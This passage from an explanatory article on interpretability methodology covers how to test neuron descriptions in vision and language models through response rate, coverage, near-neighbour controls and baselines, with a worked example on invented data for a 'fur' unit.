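Leavitt and Morcos think that interpretability research too often lacks specific, falsifiable hypotheses. They recommend stating both a null outcome and an alternative, which for a unit means saying in advance what result would count against the description. The tester should also fix in advance the threshold for activity, the number of images, the minimum score and the reasons for excluding an image. Otherwise the tester can easily try several versions of the analysis and report the best. If five independent versions each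 have a 5% chance of passing a wrong description, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass it. SIEVE has a related problem because it discards descriptions below the average rate, so its standard depends on the results.

Generating new images from the same description corrects only for luck, so fresh data should come from a source selected independently of the description, such as a new random sample of photographs that activate the unit.

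The tester can also check whether the method gives high scores when there is nothing to find. Leavitt and Morcos discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In a 2018 study, many of these maps looked almost the same after researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. The maps looked convincing partly because they emphasised edges, which people notice anyway. A similar check for LINE would run the whole search on a network with random weights. If the descriptions still had an average AUC of 0.95, the same score on a trained network would be weak evidence that LINE had found something the network learned.

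### Why exploration starts with positive tests

These remedies would be a poor way to begin studying an unfamiliar unit. Most images leave a selective unit inactive, so a tester who hasn't yet found anything that activates it learns little from another inactive image. Positive tests are an efficient way to find a promising description, and designing careful controls for every earlier idea would waste effort. Leavitt and Morcos likewise accept intuition as a starting point for research, provided that researchers then turn it into testable hypotheses.

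The bias becomes a problem when researchers present the result of the search as if it were a test. LINE's mean activation is a sensible guide for exploration, and researchers can use its list of scores to choose what to test next. For the "weightlifting" unit, "pool table" had the second-highest score, which makes it a good rival explanation. A tester could generate images of pool tables without weights or gym equipment and check whether they activate the unit as strongly as images of people lifting weights do.

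## Combining the three tests into one verdict

A description often scores high on one of response rate, coverage and specificity but low on another. This is useful because different mistakes in a description produce different patterns of scores.

### What each pattern means

The table applies only if the tester has set a pass mark for each test and has measured specificity against similar concepts, such as cats when the explanation is "dog".

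| Response rate | Coverage | Near neighbours | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Fail | The description is too narrow, like "dog" for the fur unit. |
| High | Low | Pass | The unit has another trigger, like the one that responds to dogs or cars. |
| Low | High | Pass | The description is too broad, or the concept activates the unit only in some contexts. |
| High | High | Fail | The unit responds to an attribute that the near neighbours share, but they are rare in the photographs. |
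| High | High | Pass | The description fits the unit on the kinds of image tested. |
| Low | Low | Fail | The description is wrong, or only partly overlaps with what activates the unit. |

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures occur because a description is too specific or too generic. They call a description too specific if it names only one of several triggers. A description is too generic if many images that fit it leave the unit inactive, even if all the top images fit it too. For example, "bird" is too generic for a unit that responds only to flying birds. A description can also make both mistakes, like "pet" for the fur unit, which lowers both its response rate and its coverage.

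A description can have high coverage and still fail against near neighbours. Suppose a collection contains 200 dogs and five wolves, and a unit is active on 190 of the dogs and all the wolves. The coverage of "dog" is 97% (190 of 195 active images), although the unit doesn't distinguish dogs from wolves. The description is again too narrow, but the collection contains too few wolves for coverage to reveal it.

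If the unit rarely responds to either photographs or generated images of the concept, the tester can compare the photographs that activate it with those that don't. For the flying-bird unit, the photographs that don't activate it would mostly show perched birds.

### Two error rates for language-model neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the response rate and coverage for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Bills and co-workers had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 GPT-2 XL neurons, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which were supposed to be the best.

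For the response rate, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one into a sentence. For coverage, passages that activated the neuron were collected from a large body of existing text, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each passage fit the description. A neuron counted as active if its activation was above zero. In a manual check, over 95% of the generated sentences were valid.

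On average, the response rate was 0.64, coverage was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. F1 averaged 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, but neurons often failed to respond to text that matched their description and often responded to text that didn't. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday.

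The original scores were high partly because each used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that one of the five random passages will reveal the mistake. About half of the sentences generated from the description would contain "2001", so the mistake would be obvious.

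Testers can use the same design for images, measuring the response rate on generated images and coverage on photographs. They can also copy the step of first listing 20 different instances, such as breeds of dog.

Tests of several neurons together need a random baseline too. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect the described concept from several neurons at once. With 16 neurons that had similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

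A description also needs a definite meaning before testing begins. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and others named a general concept followed by "specifically" and a narrower one. Huang and colleagues point out that such descriptions leave unclear whether the neuron should respond to the rest of the general concept. If a vision unit were described as "furry animals, specifically dogs", a tester could count a response to a cat as either a success or a failure.

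The scores themselves probably don't carry over, because they come from individual neurons in an old language model.

### Turning two rates into one score

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend a similar combination for images, using generated images to measure the response rate and crowdsourced labels to measure coverage. This solves the problem of concept images hidden among the controls, and it keeps labeling costs low because only images that activate the unit need labels.

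However, F1 doesn't show which of the two rates is low. A response rate of 90% with a coverage of 40% gives an F1 of 0.55, and so does the reverse. The description is probably too narrow in the first case and too broad in the second, so the tester should always report both rates.

F1 can also be misleading when precision and recall come from different sources. If a unit responds less often to generated images of dogs than to photographs of them, the combined score isn't the F1 for any actual collection of images. Measuring the unit's response rate on a few labelled photographs would show how large the difference is.

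Oikarinen and colleagues also explore other combinations modelled on F1. One idea is to combine CoSy's AUC with the version in which the concept predicts whether the unit is active. A perfect on/off detector for a rare concept shows why this might work:

| Change to the labels | CoSy's AUC | Other AUC | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half removed | about 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
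| Doubled at random | 0.75 | about 1.00 | 0.86 |

Each AUC barely notices one kind of mistake, but the harmonic mean falls for both.

The combined score is still too high when the concept is rare. For the earlier unit with a response rate of 95% and a coverage of 8.7%, the two AUCs are 0.97 and 0.54, and their harmonic mean is 0.70, whereas F1 is only 0.16. The second AUC also requires concept labels for photographs, so combining the AUCs doesn't save any labelling.

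### Comparing description methods with human ratings

Another approach is to measure correlation over a whole collection of images, which accounts for both kinds of mistake. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and colleagues, June 2025) did this, whereas earlier crowdsourced studies had used only a unit's top images.

The earlier figure of $600 for labelling a whole collection comes from the study's price of $0.06 for a task with 15 images, or 0.4 cents per image. With 50,000 images and three raters for each, one description of one unit would cost

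50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600.

The CVPR 2026 version, *Beyond Top Activations*, combines the selective sampling described earlier with a 20% share of uniform random sampling. Every photograph then has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling alone, so no photograph's weight can exceed 5. Without this cap, a photograph that SigLIP wrongly rated as irrelevant could distort the whole estimate if it were chosen.

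Oikarinen and colleagues also revised their estimate of the raters' error rate from 13% to 23%. For each description, they used 180 photographs and three raters, which cost $2.16. The full study covered five methods and 100 units in each of two networks, and cost $2,160. They estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method of describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, was the best method in both versions. For a fair comparison, the researchers limited it here to one concept per unit. The table shows the average correlations from June 2025. "Ratings" means the labels came from human ratings alone, and "with SigLIP" means the researchers combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimates.

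| Method | ResNet-50, ratings | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, ratings | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations leads in every column, but the columns that include SigLIP's estimates may favour it because the version in this study also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions. With ratings alone, its lead over the next best method is only about 1.2 standard errors on each network, if we treat the scores as independent. In the 2026 study, its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 with ratings alone was even smaller (0.102 against 0.093).

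Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did well because it was the only method in the study optimised for the whole range of activations. An automated comparison in the 2026 study supports this on only one of the two networks. A version of Linear Explanations that used dataset labels instead of SigLIP scored 0.270 on ViT-B/16, well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.185, but 0.179 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.190.

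The study is more convincing about the general quality of descriptions than about which method is best. A correlation of 0.2 is low even allowing for noisy labels, though a yes/no concept can't fully predict activations that vary by degree. Correlation also doesn't show what is wrong with a description, so improving it still requires the separate tests.

### A complete test of the fur unit

The following design applies all three tests to the description "dog" for the fur unit. All the data are invented. As in the earlier table, 2% of the photographs show dogs and 3% show other furry animals.

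The tester starts with 100,000 photographs that nobody used to write the description. Half are for testing "dog", and the other half are for testing a revised description if needed. The unit counts as active when its activation exceeds the 95th percentile of its activations on the first half. The tester also lists rival descriptions, including "furry animal" and "four-legged animal", and sets the pass marks before looking at any results.

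For the concept images, the tester writes ten prompts that vary the breed and the setting, such as "a photo of a poodle in a kitchen" and "a photo of a greyhound on a beach". One prompt describes a hairless dog. The generator produces ten images for each prompt, and someone who can't see the activations replaces any that don't match the prompt.

There are three sets of controls:

- 1,000 random photographs, after the tester has removed any that show dogs.
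- 100 generated images of the same settings with no animal, such as "a photo of an empty kitchen".
- 100 generated images of the same settings with a cat, fox, rabbit or bear in place of the dog.

To estimate coverage, the tester divides the 2,500 active photographs from the first half into three activation levels. Three raters look at 50 photographs from each level and choose a label for each photograph from a fixed list: dog, other furry animal, animal without fur, fluffy object, or none of these. The 450 ratings would cost $1.80 at the price in the crowdsourced study.

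| Activation | Active photographs | Labelled | Dogs | All furry animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 250 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Medium | 750 | 50 | 20 | 47 |
| Weak | 1,500 | 50 | 16 | 43 |

Weighting each level by its share of the active photographs gives the coverage of "dog":

0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 32% = 36%.

The same calculation gives 90% for "furry animal". But the tester has now used these photographs to choose between the two descriptions, so "furry animal" needs a test on the second half, with new prompts and new controls. The table shows the results for both descriptions.

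| Test | Pass mark | "Dog", first half | "Furry animal", second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | at least 80% | 89% | 94% |
| Active random photographs without the concept | at most 5% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Active images of empty settings | at most 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Active images of near neighbours | at most 20% | 88% | 11% |
| Coverage | at least 70% | 36% | 88% |

"Dog" passes the first three tests. If the tester had stopped after the random photographs and treated the unit as on or off, the AUC would have been about 0.93, which most researchers would consider a success.

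The near-neighbour test shows that the "dog" explanation needs revising, because the unit is active on 88% of the other furry animals, such as cats and rabbits, and 89% of the dogs. Low coverage alone could have meant that the unit also responded to something unrelated, such as cars. But raters labelled 54% of the active photographs as other furry animals, so the unit's response to them isn't limited to generated images.

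These results would also fit "four-legged animal", but the hairless dogs count against it. Only one of the ten images of hairless dogs activated the unit, compared with 88 of the 90 images of other dogs. Ten images from one prompt are rather weak evidence, so the near neighbours in the second round included 50 animals without fur, such as hairless cats, frogs and lizards. Only three of them activated the unit.

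The other 50 near neighbours are rugs, coats and other fluffy objects, and eight of them (16%) activate the unit. That rate is low enough to pass, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 29%. The tester can reject "dog" with confidence but should generate more rug images before concluding that the unit needs an animal and not just fur.

Correlation would also favour "furry animal" (0.89) over "dog" (0.56), using the counts from the earlier table and treating the unit as on or off. But a tester who hadn't thought of "furry animal" would see only the 0.56, which is far higher than the average for any method in the crowdsourced study. A description can therefore score very well by current standards and still name the wrong concept.

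### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a test like this only if the paper gives enough detail for them to interpret each rate and recalculate it under other assumptions. A paper should include:

- The exact description, with a rule for borderline cases such as wolves, puppies and toy dogs.
- How the researchers chose the units. Huang and colleagues' 0.56 means something different because they tested only descriptions that had already scored highly.
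- The threshold for activity, how the researchers set it, and how they reduced a channel's map of activations to one number.
- The generator, every prompt, the number of images per prompt, and the number of images they discarded, with reasons.
- The false-alarm rate for each kind of control separately, and how they checked that the controls lacked the concept.
- The source of the photographs for coverage, the number labelled at each activation level, and how often the raters agreed.
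- The response rate and coverage separately, with confidence intervals that account for images sharing a prompt, even if the paper also gives F1 or a correlation.
- The same scores for descriptions randomly reassigned to other units, as a baseline.
- The pass marks, when the researchers fixed them, and any descriptions they tried and rejected.

Publishing the images, activations and labels would be even better. A reader who suspected that the fur unit responded to rugs could then look at the eight rug images that activated it, or raise the activation threshold and see whether those images still exceeded it.
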